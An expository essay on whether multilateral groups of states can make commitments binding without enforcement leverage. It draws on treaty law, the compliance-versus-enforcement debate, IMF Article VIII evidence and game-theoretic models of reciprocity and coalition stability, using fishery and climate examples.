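# Can multilateral negotiating groups bind states when members lack the leverage to enforce commitments?

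## What it means for a group of states to bind its members

States make many of their promises to one another in groups such as treaty-drafting conferences, the standing bodies that treaties create, leaders' summits, and coalitions formed around a single crisis. There is no world government to punish a state that breaks its word. If a group's members are weak, or if the state whose conduct matters most is stronger than the rest, the group may have no obvious way to make anyone comply. Diplomats have long faced this problem in arms control, trade and environmental protection, and they now face it with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

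A binding commitment between states is a promise that creates a duty under international law. Governments also speak of "politically binding" commitments, which are public promises that create no legal duty. Neither term implies enforcement, which means penalizing a state for breaking a commitment.

A hypothetical fishery illustrates compliance, depth, free riding and leverage. Suppose five states fish the same waters and agree that each will land at most 80 tonnes a year. A state that lands 75 tonnes is in compliance, because its conduct matches the commitment, whether or not the commitment caused it. Depth is how far an agreement makes a state depart from what it would have done without one. The limit has no depth for a state that would have landed 75 tonnes anyway, but it is much deeper for one that would have landed 120. A sixth state that stays out of the agreement and lands 150 tonnes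 is a free rider, because it benefits from fish stocks that the others' restraint has preserved. A member that signs and then overfishes is also a free rider. What the five can do about the sixth state depends on their leverage, which is the ability to impose a loss, or withhold a benefit, large enough to change another state's choice. If the sixth state sells most of its fish in their markets, a threat to close those markets may outweigh the value of the extra catch, but the threat has no force if the state eats its fish at home.

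### How a state takes on a legal duty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets the rules for making treaties. It covers any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title, so a "protocol" can bind as firmly as a "treaty". Negotiators first adopt a text. This requires the consent of every state that helped draw it up or, at an international conference, a two-thirds vote, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

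Adopting a treaty does not bind any state to its substantive terms. Each state must still express its consent to be bound, and a signature does this only where the treaty or the negotiators give it that effect. Otherwise the state signs first and consents later by ratifying, an international act that often follows a vote in its legislature. Until it ratifies, the state has a limited duty to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. The treaty must also enter into force. It may include a minimum participation clause, which sets the number or share of states that must join before it takes effect. If the negotiators don't agree on a rule for entry into force, all of them must consent first.

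Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, or "treaties must be kept". Under Article 27, a party cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty. A treaty creates no obligation for an outside state unless that state accepts the obligation expressly and in writing, although a treaty rule may separately become binding on outside states as customary law.

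Consent can also be partial. Unless the treaty rules it out, a state may attach a reservation, a statement that certain provisions will not apply to it or will apply in a changed form, if the reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) show in *The Concept of Legalization* that drafters can also soften the text itself. Parties to the UN climate convention must act to limit emissions, but only after considering their own development priorities and circumstances. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

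None of these steps supplies a means of enforcement. Abbott and colleagues grade international arrangements by obligation (whether a rule is legally binding), precision (how exactly it defines the required conduct) and delegation (how much authority states have given third parties to interpret and apply it). They deliberately leave compliance out of their definition because otherwise nobody could investigate whether legal form improves it. They also depart from the view that law requires a coercive sovereign, a test that virtually no international institution would pass.

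A breach changes what the injured state may lawfully do. The state at fault owes reparation, preferably by restoring the earlier situation and otherwise through money or an apology. Because such remedies are often hard to obtain, international law permits self-help. The injured state may, for instance, withdraw an equivalent trade concession or suspend foreign aid, provided its response is proportionate and respects the restrictions on the use of force. This right is of little use to a small state that lacks the means to retaliate.

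When a state breaks a non-binding promise, other governments cannot use these legal routes, though they can still protest and respond politically. It is less clear how much the distinction between binding and non-binding promises changes how states behave. Abbott and colleagues leave that question to further research, observing only that states frame their agreements carefully, which suggests they believe the distinction matters.

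### What different groups can produce

States convene a treaty conference to write the text of a treaty. Delegates to the conference that produced the Vienna Convention met in the spring of 1968 and again in the spring of 1969. They adopted the text that May, and it entered into force in January 1980. A conference can produce the strongest legal form available, but each state is bound only if it later agrees to be.

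A standing treaty body is the regular meeting of the parties to an existing treaty, such as the annual climate conference. It can review how parties carry out the treaty and can negotiate additions to it. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind an existing party that declines to accept it. Even so, repeated negotiation can turn a loose commitment into a firmer one. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer set out duties in mostly general terms, and two years later states added the Montreal Protocol, which has precise and detailed rules.

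An informal group such as the G7, which brings together the leaders of seven large democracies, has no founding treaty. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, in *France's action in the G7*, says the group has no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members. Such a group can issue declarations and coordinate what its members do under their own national powers. *Soft Pooling* (Abbott and Biersteker, 2024) describes this as collective decision-making that creates no legal obligations and delegates no authority.

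States increasingly choose informal organisations. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, count 27 informal intergovernmental organisations in 1990 and more than 140 since, while the number of formal ones rose only from 320 to 340. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that states substitute informal bodies for formal ones when they need speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. The absence of enforcement is therefore part of the appeal for some governments.

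An ad hoc group forms at short notice, for a limited time and with one task. Diplomats have many names for those that work on peace negotiations, and *Minilateral Mechanisms for Peacemaking in a Multipolar World* (Whitfield, 2025) covers "friends", contact groups, troikas, quads and quints. These groups can mediate, apply pressure or pool resources, but a settlement they broker creates treaty duties only for states that consent to it. *Informal Groups of States and the UN Security Council* (Prantl, 2005) argues that informal groups let states escape the Council's structural constraints and give a voice to those with a stake in a conflict.

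### Consensus and the least willing member

In most of these settings a majority cannot outvote a reluctant state. In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz reproduce data showing that unanimity or consensus accounted for 47% of the formal decision rules in international environmental regimes and 79% of the rules that states used in practice.

The political scientist Arild Underdal concluded that collective action is limited to the "measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" when every significant party must agree, each considers only its own payoff, and the alternative is that each acts alone. Suppose the tightest limits that the five fishing states would accept are 50, 55, 60, 70 and 80 tonnes. The tightest limit acceptable to all five is 80 tonnes, even though four of them wanted a stricter one.

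Hovi and Sprinz accept this logic but think it applies to fewer cases than scholars often assume. A state has a real veto only if the others need its participation. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, entered into force although the United States had repudiated it. In the fishery, four states could agree on 70 tonnes without the fifth, but it would then be another free rider.

Reluctant states can also be brought to accept commitments they first resisted. When the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s, Britain was the least ambitious member. The other governments compensated Britain's coalition partners until it stood alone, and it then conceded. Talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled when decisions required unanimity, and agreement on an ambitious standard became possible after the Community changed to majority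 voting. In both cases, the members had unusually many other dealings to trade against one another, so the examples may not carry over to a group that meets once a year.

Much also depends on how a chair interprets "consensus". In UN practice it means that no state formally objects, which requires less than active support from everyone. Rietig, Peringer and colleagues (2023), in *Unanimity or standing aside?*, point out that a state can voice disagreement and then stand aside so that the others can proceed. Parties to the UN climate convention never adopted formal rules of procedure because they could not agree on voting. Their chairs have mostly treated consensus as unanimity, so in practice each of the more than 190 countries has a veto. At a session in Bonn in June 2019, a single negotiator opposed moving a stalled discussion into a meeting without observers, and the chair dropped the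 idea at once.

On other occasions, chairs have declared consensus over some parties' objections, which made the process less predictable. Rietig and colleagues would prefer chairs to ask objectors openly whether they will stand aside. This could help when a government needs to save face at home. They concede that no rule can stop a party intent on obstruction.

### What the Security Council can order

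The Security Council is the main exception to government by consent, though states consent to its authority in advance when they join the United Nations. Under Article 25 of the Charter, they agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Under Chapter VII, the Council must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then order measures short of force, including a partial or complete halt to economic relations, the cutting of transport and communications, and the severing of diplomatic ties. If it considers these inadequate, it may take military action, including blockade. The Council has no army of its own, and under the Charter members are to supply troops through separate agreements that each must ratify.

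A decision of this kind takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it by voting against. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions on peaceful settlement but not from those under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. It can also block its own suspension or expulsion, because the General Assembly can suspend or expel a member only on the Council's recommendation. A state that wins a case at the International Court of Justice may ask the Council to enforce the judgment, but the losing state may hold a veto.

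The veto can also help enforcement. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked economic sanctions, so imposing them depended on the least enthusiastic. Once the sanctions were in place, as Hovi and Sprinz note, lifting them required nine votes and no veto, so the most enthusiastic permanent member could keep them going alone.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its veto paralysed the Security Council. Biedermann and Stephen's *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance* traces the creation of the Ukraine Defence Contact Group that April to this paralysis. The group brought together 57 states and the European Union to coordinate military aid. It could not order Russia to do anything, but its members could increase Russia's losses by arming Ukraine.

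Legal force and enforcement capacity therefore vary separately, and there are examples of every combination.

| | Substantial capacity to impose costs | Little capacity to impose costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Legally binding** | Security Council sanctions on Iraq, 1990 | Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, 1985 |
| **Not legally binding** | Ukraine Defence Contact Group, 2022 | Forest Principles from the Rio conference, 1992 |

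These placements are matters of judgement, and they can shift with the target. The UN Security Council, for example, could cut off Iraq's trade but not Russia's. A commitment gets its legal force from the instrument that contains it, but the capacity to enforce it depends mostly on what the members own, buy, sell or can withhold, and on which state they are trying to hold to it.

### Three problems in one question

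Asking whether a group can "bind states" runs together three problems, and a group may solve one of them while failing at the others.

Willing members are the easiest to bind, because they want the common result and will do their share if the rest do too. Treaty law lets them define the duty and make it outlast a change of government. They are still tempted to free ride, so they need verification (procedures to check whether others comply) and some reason to expect that cheating will not benefit the cheater.

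A reluctant member is harder to bind because the rules of consent let it hold out for a weaker text, attach a reservation, sign without ratifying, or join and later withdraw. The other members can offer it something in return, isolate it, or go ahead without it, but each tactic works only if the reluctant state values what the group can give or withhold.

The group's treaty does not legally bind a powerful outsider unless the outsider accepts it or its rules become customary law. If the outsider is also a permanent member of the Security Council, it can veto any Council order to comply. Middle powers would face this problem over frontier AI. These states have economic or diplomatic weight but cannot match the United States or China alone, and both countries hold a veto. Making the middle powers' agreement more binding would not by itself change what either country does. Similarly, the five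 fishing states could keep to their limit for decades without changing what the sixth does, and whether their restraint saved the stock would depend on how much the sixth could catch.

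## What the compliance record shows and what it hides

A negotiating group's lack of leverage matters less if states usually keep their treaty commitments without being forced to. Scholars have often repeated the American lawyer Louis Henkin's remark that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" almost all of the time. In the 1990s they argued over what such a record would prove. A managerial school held that the parties can correct most breaches through consultation and assistance. An enforcement school answered that states comply readily because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway, and that harder promises need the threat of a penalty.

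### The case for managing breaches

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) set out the managerial position. They took a general tendency to comply as a working assumption, not a finding, because they doubted that anyone could measure the rate of compliance. Iraq, for example, respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to turn that into a percentage. In their view, the rival claim that states keep treaties only when it suits them is also an assumption.

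They gave several reasons for preferring their own view. Governments have limited time for analysis, so officials tend to follow an existing rule instead of reassessing whether it is worth following. Negotiators shape a treaty to fit their governments' interests before anyone signs it. States also appear to feel obliged to keep their treaties, since otherwise they would hardly spend years arguing over the wording. Those arguments are weak evidence of obligation, because a state that meant to promise only what it was already doing would argue just as carefully.

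Chayes and Chayes think governments seldom break treaties on purpose. Often the rule is unclear. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty of the post-war decades, prohibited import quotas, so the Nixon administration's trade lawyers devised a nominally voluntary arrangement under which Japanese steelmakers limited their sales to the United States. It was debatable whether this broke the rule. Some states lack the staff, money or expertise to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half its members had fully met the requirement to report their consumption, and most of the rest were developing countries that needed technical help. Large economic changes also take time, so a count of breaches in any one year can make a treaty look worse than it is.

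If these are the usual causes, punishment is a poor remedy. Chayes and Chayes would rather resolve disputes about what a treaty means, pay for technical help, make each party's conduct visible, and keep asking a suspect government to explain itself until it must either comply or openly defy the rule. They cite a radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory. American officials objected for years without withdrawing from the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

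The United States had added pressure to persuasion in this case by tying progress on future arms agreements to the outcome. Chayes and Chayes also describe how Japan, after years of failed appeals, agreed to a temporary halt to whaling when the United States threatened trade sanctions. Their examples therefore leave it uncertain how well persuasion works when no negotiating party has leverage.

### The enforcement school's reply

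In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) called the managerial school's descriptive findings "largely correct" but attacked the policy advice it drew from them. They compared its reasoning to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds that her district's orchestras make as few mistakes as a rival district's, although they rehearse far less. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking the possibility that her orchestras now play easier music.

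States choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A high compliance rate could mean that states will keep any promise without enforcement, but it could equally mean that they make only promises that don't need it.

Downs and colleagues tried to tell these possibilities apart by looking at depth, using the situation at signature or the earlier trend as a rough baseline. In the game theory behind their view, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation as an agreement deepens, so deeper agreements need heavier penalties. They therefore expected to find few deep agreements without enforcement.

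Many Cold War agreements required little of the states that signed them. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. The second SALT treaty left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%. In the Mediterranean, governments reached consensus on a pollution plan by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution went on increasing. In trade, by contrast, enforcement grew stronger as commitments deepened. Under GATT, a government could block a ruling against itself, and members used authorised sanctions only once. In the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization, governments agreed to much deeper liberalisation and made authorisation to retaliate almost automatic.

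Some agreements do not fit so easily. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) eliminated a whole category of missiles, and the strategic arms reduction treaty (START) cut warheads by about 40%, both without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues admit that there is "no easy answer". They suggest that these treaties may be shallower than they look, because the baseline is how the Soviet Union would have behaved without them, and the Soviet system was disappearing. That explanation works better for START than for the INF treaty, which the two governments signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. It also risks being circular, because if scholars can revise the baseline after the event, they can call any deep agreement without enforcement shallow.

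Downs and colleagues are more convincing about the breaches themselves. After the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, several navies built ships that exceeded the permitted or announced tonnage, and confusion about the text cannot explain most of the excess. Under GATT, governments kept subsidies and import barriers that other members clearly did not expect, because domestic industries demanded them and rewarded the politicians who agreed.

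Both schools cite oil tankers as support. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea with its ballast water. Captains were out of sight, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks on new tankers, which keep oil out of the water. The tanks were expensive, yet nearly every owner complied. Chayes and Chayes stress that shipping authorities could easily check for a tank. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could turn away or detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, and that a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000. These explanations are compatible. Tanks were easy to inspect, and owners cared about the inspection because a port could act on it.

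The disagreement comes down to how often treaty partners are seriously tempted to cheat. Downs and colleagues accept that their argument "fizzles" if treaties that create this temptation are rare, and they saw no direct way to count them, since that would require a list of all the treaties that states might have written. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for compliance than dispute settlement and enforcement combined, but they object that governments know little about how to produce such changes on purpose.

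### Article VIII and the selection problem

The orchestra story is an example of what statisticians call a selection problem. States choose which treaties to join, so members may differ from non-members before the treaty has any effect. One rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which oversees the international payments system and lends to governments in difficulty, has given scholars an unusually good chance to study this problem.

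Governments that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as bills for imports and interest on foreign debt. Acceptance is voluntary, since new members can keep their existing restrictions indefinitely under a transitional arrangement, and many have done so for decades. A government that accepts cannot formally withdraw its acceptance. The IMF gives no direct reward for accepting and has rarely used its power to punish a breach, so Article VIII is close to a pure case of a binding commitment without enforcement.

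*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) used yearly data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997 to examine why governments accept the duty, when they comply with it, and whether accepting it changes their policy. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of a region's members that had signed was associated with a 31% higher rate of acceptance. Signatories were also much more likely to impose restrictions when others in their region were doing so. Signatories that were borrowing from the IMF restricted payments more often than other signatories, even after Simmons controlled for economic conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the IMF was enforcing the rule through its loans. Simmons concluded that governments complied mainly to protect their reputation with traders and investors.

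Signatories restricted payments much less often than other states. In von Stein's figures from the same data (*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, 2005), signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26%), and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746 (76%). Even 26% is much more than the occasional lapse that Henkin's remark suggests, although not every restriction was a breach, because the IMF's board can approve temporary ones. The Dominican Republic kept restrictions in all 31 years, while 38 signatories had clean records.

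Richer and more open economies were more likely to sign and also had less need for restrictions, so the gap of 50 percentage points does not measure the effect of signing. After Simmons controlled for the differences she could measure, signatories were still up to 27% less likely to restrict payments than non-signatories.

Von Stein objects that a government firmly committed to open markets is more likely to sign, and more likely to keep payments free whether or not it signs. Nobody can measure that commitment, and researchers who leave it out will credit the treaty with what the government already intended to do. The IMF's procedure makes this problem worse, because its staff generally encouraged members to remove their restrictions before urging them to sign.

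The timing supports von Stein. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before signature. It dropped a little further just after signing, then slowly rose again. With other measured factors held constant, states within four years of signing were 18% less likely to restrict payments than other non-signatories, and she could not distinguish their behaviour from that of states that had already signed. She then built a statistical model that estimates the decisions to sign and to restrict together, to allow for unmeasured influences on both, and in that model signing had little effect of its own.

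Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them, so evidence of screening does not rule out an effect. They also argued that von Stein's result depended heavily on her model's assumptions. When they compared signatories with closely similar non-signatories, they again found a substantial effect, close to Simmons's original estimate. But this kind of matching relies on characteristics that researchers can observe, so it cannot fully answer an objection about unobserved ones.

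The same data therefore support estimates ranging from almost no effect to a reduction of about a quarter, depending on how the analyst handles the unmeasured differences. None of these estimates settles whether some governments lifted their restrictions in order to qualify for Article VIII status. If so, the rule changed their conduct before they signed, and a comparison of behaviour before and after signature would miss that effect. This matters to a group designing a commitment, because conditions of entry may accomplish more than the duties that follow.

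### Pooling the evidence

We can't tell from a single rule about payments what treaties do in general. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) tried to combine the quantitative evidence from every field. Hoffman described the work in an article for the civic organisation Democracy Without Borders. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had estimated a treaty's impact, then statistically pooled the results of the 82 stronger studies.

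Hoffman and colleagues found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced the effects their drafters intended. Where treaties did work, the researchers found signs that they worked more through socialisation and shared norms than through slower legal processes. Of the treaty features they compared that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make treaties more effective in other fields, including the environment and human rights. In the policy brief *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman write cautiously that enforcement mechanisms "could lead to" better results.

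This is only tentative support for Downs and colleagues, because pooling studies does not remove the selection problem. States choose whether to put enforcement into a treaty, just as they choose whether to join one. If governments write penalties mainly into treaties they already care about, those treaties will perform better even if nobody ever imposes a penalty. Trade and finance treaties may also succeed for reasons other than enforcement, since exporters and investors on both sides often want them to work. Their success also does not show that penalties are essential, because Article VIII is a finance rule and has operated almost without them.

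This literature also uses "enforcement" broadly. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (2016), a published plan for a systematic review of this type, grouped legal penalties and fines with "naming and shaming". A group without leverage can criticise a state publicly but may have no way to fine it or close a market to it. Such a group cannot learn from an average over all these measures whether public criticism is the one that works.

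Pooled studies also measure different things. The same plan listed economic growth, health and trade flows as possible outcomes, and proposed separate comparisons by field, number of member states and study design, since each might change the apparent effect. A trade agreement's effects can appear in customs data within a few years, but a weapons ban succeeds when the banned conduct does not occur, which leaves researchers little to count. Treaties that nearly every state has joined are also hard to assess because few non-members remain for comparison. A weak average result may therefore mean that the treaties failed or that the available methods could not detect their effects.

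### What unenforced commitments change

Human rights treaties usually carry few penalties, and some governments ratify them for appearances. Statistical studies have often found no benefit from ratification, but *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* (2019) notes that results have varied by treaty and by method of analysis. Earlier work by Simmons on the same convention found a weak improvement in measles vaccination after ratification and no significant change for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. These two results cover one treaty and one area of public health, so they can't support a general estimate, but they count against the claim that unenforced promises never matter.

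A promise with neither legal force nor penalties may do even less. The World Health Organization's members adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad, partly out of concern for poorer countries that were losing staff. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* (2016) reports interviews in four high-income countries four years after the code's adoption. Most interviewees knew of no significant change in policy or regulation resulting from the code, and interviews eleven months after adoption had found much the same. Any effect should have been easiest to notice in these countries because they recruit health workers, though interviews can miss gradual influence.

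The evidence from environmental agreements depends on the stage examined. Downs and colleagues note that most of the early cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, and they cite work suggesting that the protocol mainly formalized reductions producers were already prepared to make. Chayes and Chayes read the same history as evidence that a modest start can lead to deeper commitments. The protocol first required a 50% cut in the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out completely by that date, a change that compliance data from 1989 would have given little reason to expect.

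The record makes it plausible that unenforced commitments sometimes change what states do. The best evidence comes from Article VIII, in finance, though the size of the effect there is still disputed. Nobody has produced a credible general estimate. The evidence is thinnest for deep commitments that carry no penalty and that members have strong reasons to break, because states have written so few of them. The INF treaty and START are among the best candidates, but both were between superpowers that could each rebuild their forces if the other cheated, a threat most members of a negotiating group cannot match.

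## How members enforce an agreement on one another by reciprocity

The superpowers' threat to rebuild their forces is an example of reciprocity, which means answering a breach by withdrawing one's own compliance or an equivalent concession. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it, given how the others would respond to a breach. Reciprocity is the most obvious way for a group of states to achieve this because it needs no court or police force. Whether it works depends on how soon the others respond and how much their response would harm the state that broke the agreement.

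### Two states and a repeated temptation

Suppose two states share a fishing ground and agree to limit their catch. If both keep to the limit, each gains 3 a season. If both overfish, each gains 1. If only one overfishes, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. In a single season, each state does better by overfishing, whatever the other does, so both overfish and each gains 1 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

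Repetition can change the outcome, because a state that cheats this season may be worse off later. T is the payoff from cheating alone, R is the payoff from mutual restraint, and P is the payoff when both overfish. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is how much a government values a benefit next season compared with the same benefit now. Suppose each state keeps to the limit until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then overfishes permanently. If discovery takes L seasons, the cheating state gets T in each of those seasons and P in every season after that.

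Keeping to the limit forever is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

and cheating is worth

T(1 − d^L) / (1 − d) + d^L × P / (1 − d).

Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging shows that restraint pays at least as well as cheating when

**d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).**

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. For each delay, the table gives the lowest discount factor that sustains restraint and the value of cheating to a government with a discount factor of 0.8. Permanent restraint is worth 15 to that government.

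| Seasons before discovery (L) | Lowest d that sustains restraint | Value of cheating when d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 16.8 |

This government would keep the agreement if its partner noticed cheating within a season or two, but would break an otherwise identical agreement if discovery took four.

The discount factor reflects both impatience and the risk that the arrangement will collapse. A government that values next season's catch at 90% of this season's, and sees a one-in-ten chance of collapse each season, has an effective discount factor of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. That is too low to sustain restraint with a four-season delay. If both states know which season will be the last, reciprocity fails completely. Nobody can punish cheating in the final season, so both will cheat then. That removes any reason for restraint in the season before, and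 so on back to the first.

Permanent retaliation is also an extreme assumption. If the injured state overfishes for only one season and then forgives, the cheating state gains 2 now and loses 2 a season later, which doesn't deter a government that discounts the future. Two seasons of retaliation are enough if d is at least 0.62. Milder punishment therefore works only if governments are more patient, but it keeps a false alarm from ending the agreement permanently when states misread each other.

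### What an institution can add

In the 1970s and 1980s, many scholars thought that international cooperation needed a dominant state to organise and police it, and some expected it to decay as American power declined. The political scientist Robert Keohane disputed this in *After Hegemony* (1984). He argued that states have their own reasons to maintain international institutions, which reduce uncertainty and make agreements easier to negotiate and monitor. In his account, institutions help mainly by supplying information, and the members carry out any punishment.

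In the fishing example, reporting rules and inspections shorten the delay L. An inspectorate that cuts L from four seasons to one lowers the discount factor needed for compliance from 0.84 to 0.50, even though it can't fine anyone. L was in effect very long under the early limits on oil discharges from tankers, so even a patient shipowner had little reason to comply. An institution can also settle what counts as a breach, so that members don't retaliate over a misunderstanding.

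Better information does not change the payoffs, however. Suppose one of the two fishing states has plenty of fish elsewhere and would get 2.9 a season if the agreement collapsed, instead of 1. The right-hand side of the condition rises to 2/2.1, so that state needs a discount factor of at least 0.95 even if its partner discovers cheating after one season. If it would do as well without the agreement as with it, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Keohane's argument therefore applies best to states that can already hurt one another, and much less well to a weak group trying to hold a strong member to its word.

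### Why the threat weakens in a larger group

If one of two fishing states retaliates against the other for cheating, it harms both the cheater and itself. In a larger group, retaliation may also harm members that have complied. The problem is worst for public goods, such as a stable climate, whose benefits nobody can be excluded from. A state cannot withdraw its emission cuts from one country and keep them in place for the rest.

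The economist Scott Barrett analysed such agreements with two models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In the first, states decide whether to join, and their choices help determine the terms. The second is a repeated game like the one above, with the added condition that members must not prefer to drop a punishment when the time comes to carry it out. In both models, when many countries share the resource, an agreement achieves little more than they would without cooperating.

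Economists call such an agreement internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Both definitions assume that the other states keep their membership decisions unchanged.

A simplified case shows how these tests work. Ten identical states each decide whether to limit their emissions. A state that does so loses 2.5, and every state, including that one, gains 1. A state acting alone would lose more than it gained, so it does nothing. Members of a coalition choose what is best for the coalition. Each time a member limits its emissions, a coalition of two would gain 2 in total, which is less than the 2.5 lost, but a coalition of three would gain 3, so its members limit their emissions.

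| States restraining | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 30 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 75 |

A coalition of three is stable. If one member left, restraint would no longer be worthwhile for the other two and they would stop, so the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0. An outsider that joined would see its payoff fall from 3 to 1.5. A coalition of four is not stable, because a member that left would still benefit from the other three's restraint and would raise its payoff from 1.5 to 3. Members of every larger coalition also gain by leaving. When all ten states are members, for example, each receives 7.5, but a state that left would receive 9.

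The stable coalition achieves 22.5 of a possible 75, or 30%. With a hundred states and the same costs and benefits, it would still have only three members and would achieve 3% of the possible gain. If there were ten states but restraint cost 8.5 instead of 2.5, nine would form a stable coalition, since restraint would leave a coalition of eight worse off. They would achieve 90% of the possible gain, but that gain would be only 15. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, calls a similar result "important yet depressing": cooperation is often harder to achieve when there is most to gain from it.

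On paper, the ten states could do better by threatening to abandon the agreement altogether if anyone left. A state that left would gain an extra 1.5 for one period and then lose 7.5 in each later one, so the threat would deter any state with a discount factor of at least 0.17. General results of this type in game theory, known as folk theorems, show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome.

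States have little reason to believe the threat. Once one state has left, the other nine each get 6.5 if they continue and nothing if they stop. To take 9 from the leaver, they would have to give up 58.5 in total. They would be strongly tempted to renegotiate and continue without the leaver, and a state that foresees this will leave. A minimum participation clause that required all ten states would face the same problem, because the nine could write a new treaty with a lower threshold. As Barrett points out, governments do renegotiate their treaties, although the folk theorems assume they can't.

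Two states can overcome this difficulty more easily than ten. In the fishing example, the state that cheated could make amends by keeping to the limit for a season while its victim overfished. The victim would gain 5 that season instead of 3, so it would not want to waive the punishment. If one of ten states made amends by restraining itself while the other nine did not, each of the nine would receive 1 instead of 7.5, so they would all rather forgive it. Barrett concludes that with three or more parties it may be impossible to design a self-enforcing treaty that sustains full cooperation. He thinks regional problems are easier, partly because they involve fewer states and partly because neighbours deal with one another more often.

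Negotiators who insist on including every state may have to weaken the commitment until none wants to leave. Barrett describes this as another form of free riding, in which every party joins but does too little. A weaker agreement that includes everyone can still be the better choice when costs fall as more states take part.

The example assumes that the states are identical and deal with one another only on emissions. Real groups include large states whose departure would matter more, and their members can link the agreement to other issues, such as by penalising outsiders' trade.

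### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped industrialised countries' emissions for 2008 to 2012. The United Nations' *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) sets out the penalty the parties devised, which did not require them to raise their own emissions in retaliation. After experts had reviewed its figures for the last year of the period, a country had 100 days to buy enough permits from others to cover any excess. If it was still over its cap, a ten-member enforcement branch would declare it in breach and deduct 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period for every tonne of excess. The country would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and could not sell permits until the branch reinstated it.

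Barrett (2008) objected in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a country would have to impose the main punishment on itself. It had to consent to its cap for the next period, so it could demand a looser one to offset the deduction. It could also accept the new cap and miss it again, carrying the debt forward indefinitely. The IPCC (2007), the UN's scientific panel on climate change, reported the same criticism. The penalties were also not legally binding when Barrett wrote, because Article 18 of the protocol required the parties to adopt binding penalties by amendment and they had not done so.

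Barrett also doubted that countries would support a ban on permit trading. Banning a large seller would raise permit prices for innocent buyers, and banning a large buyer would lower them for innocent sellers. The rules reduced this danger somewhat, because members of the enforcement branch served as individuals, not as government delegates. But the rules suspended only the right to sell, and a country that has exceeded its cap usually needs to buy.

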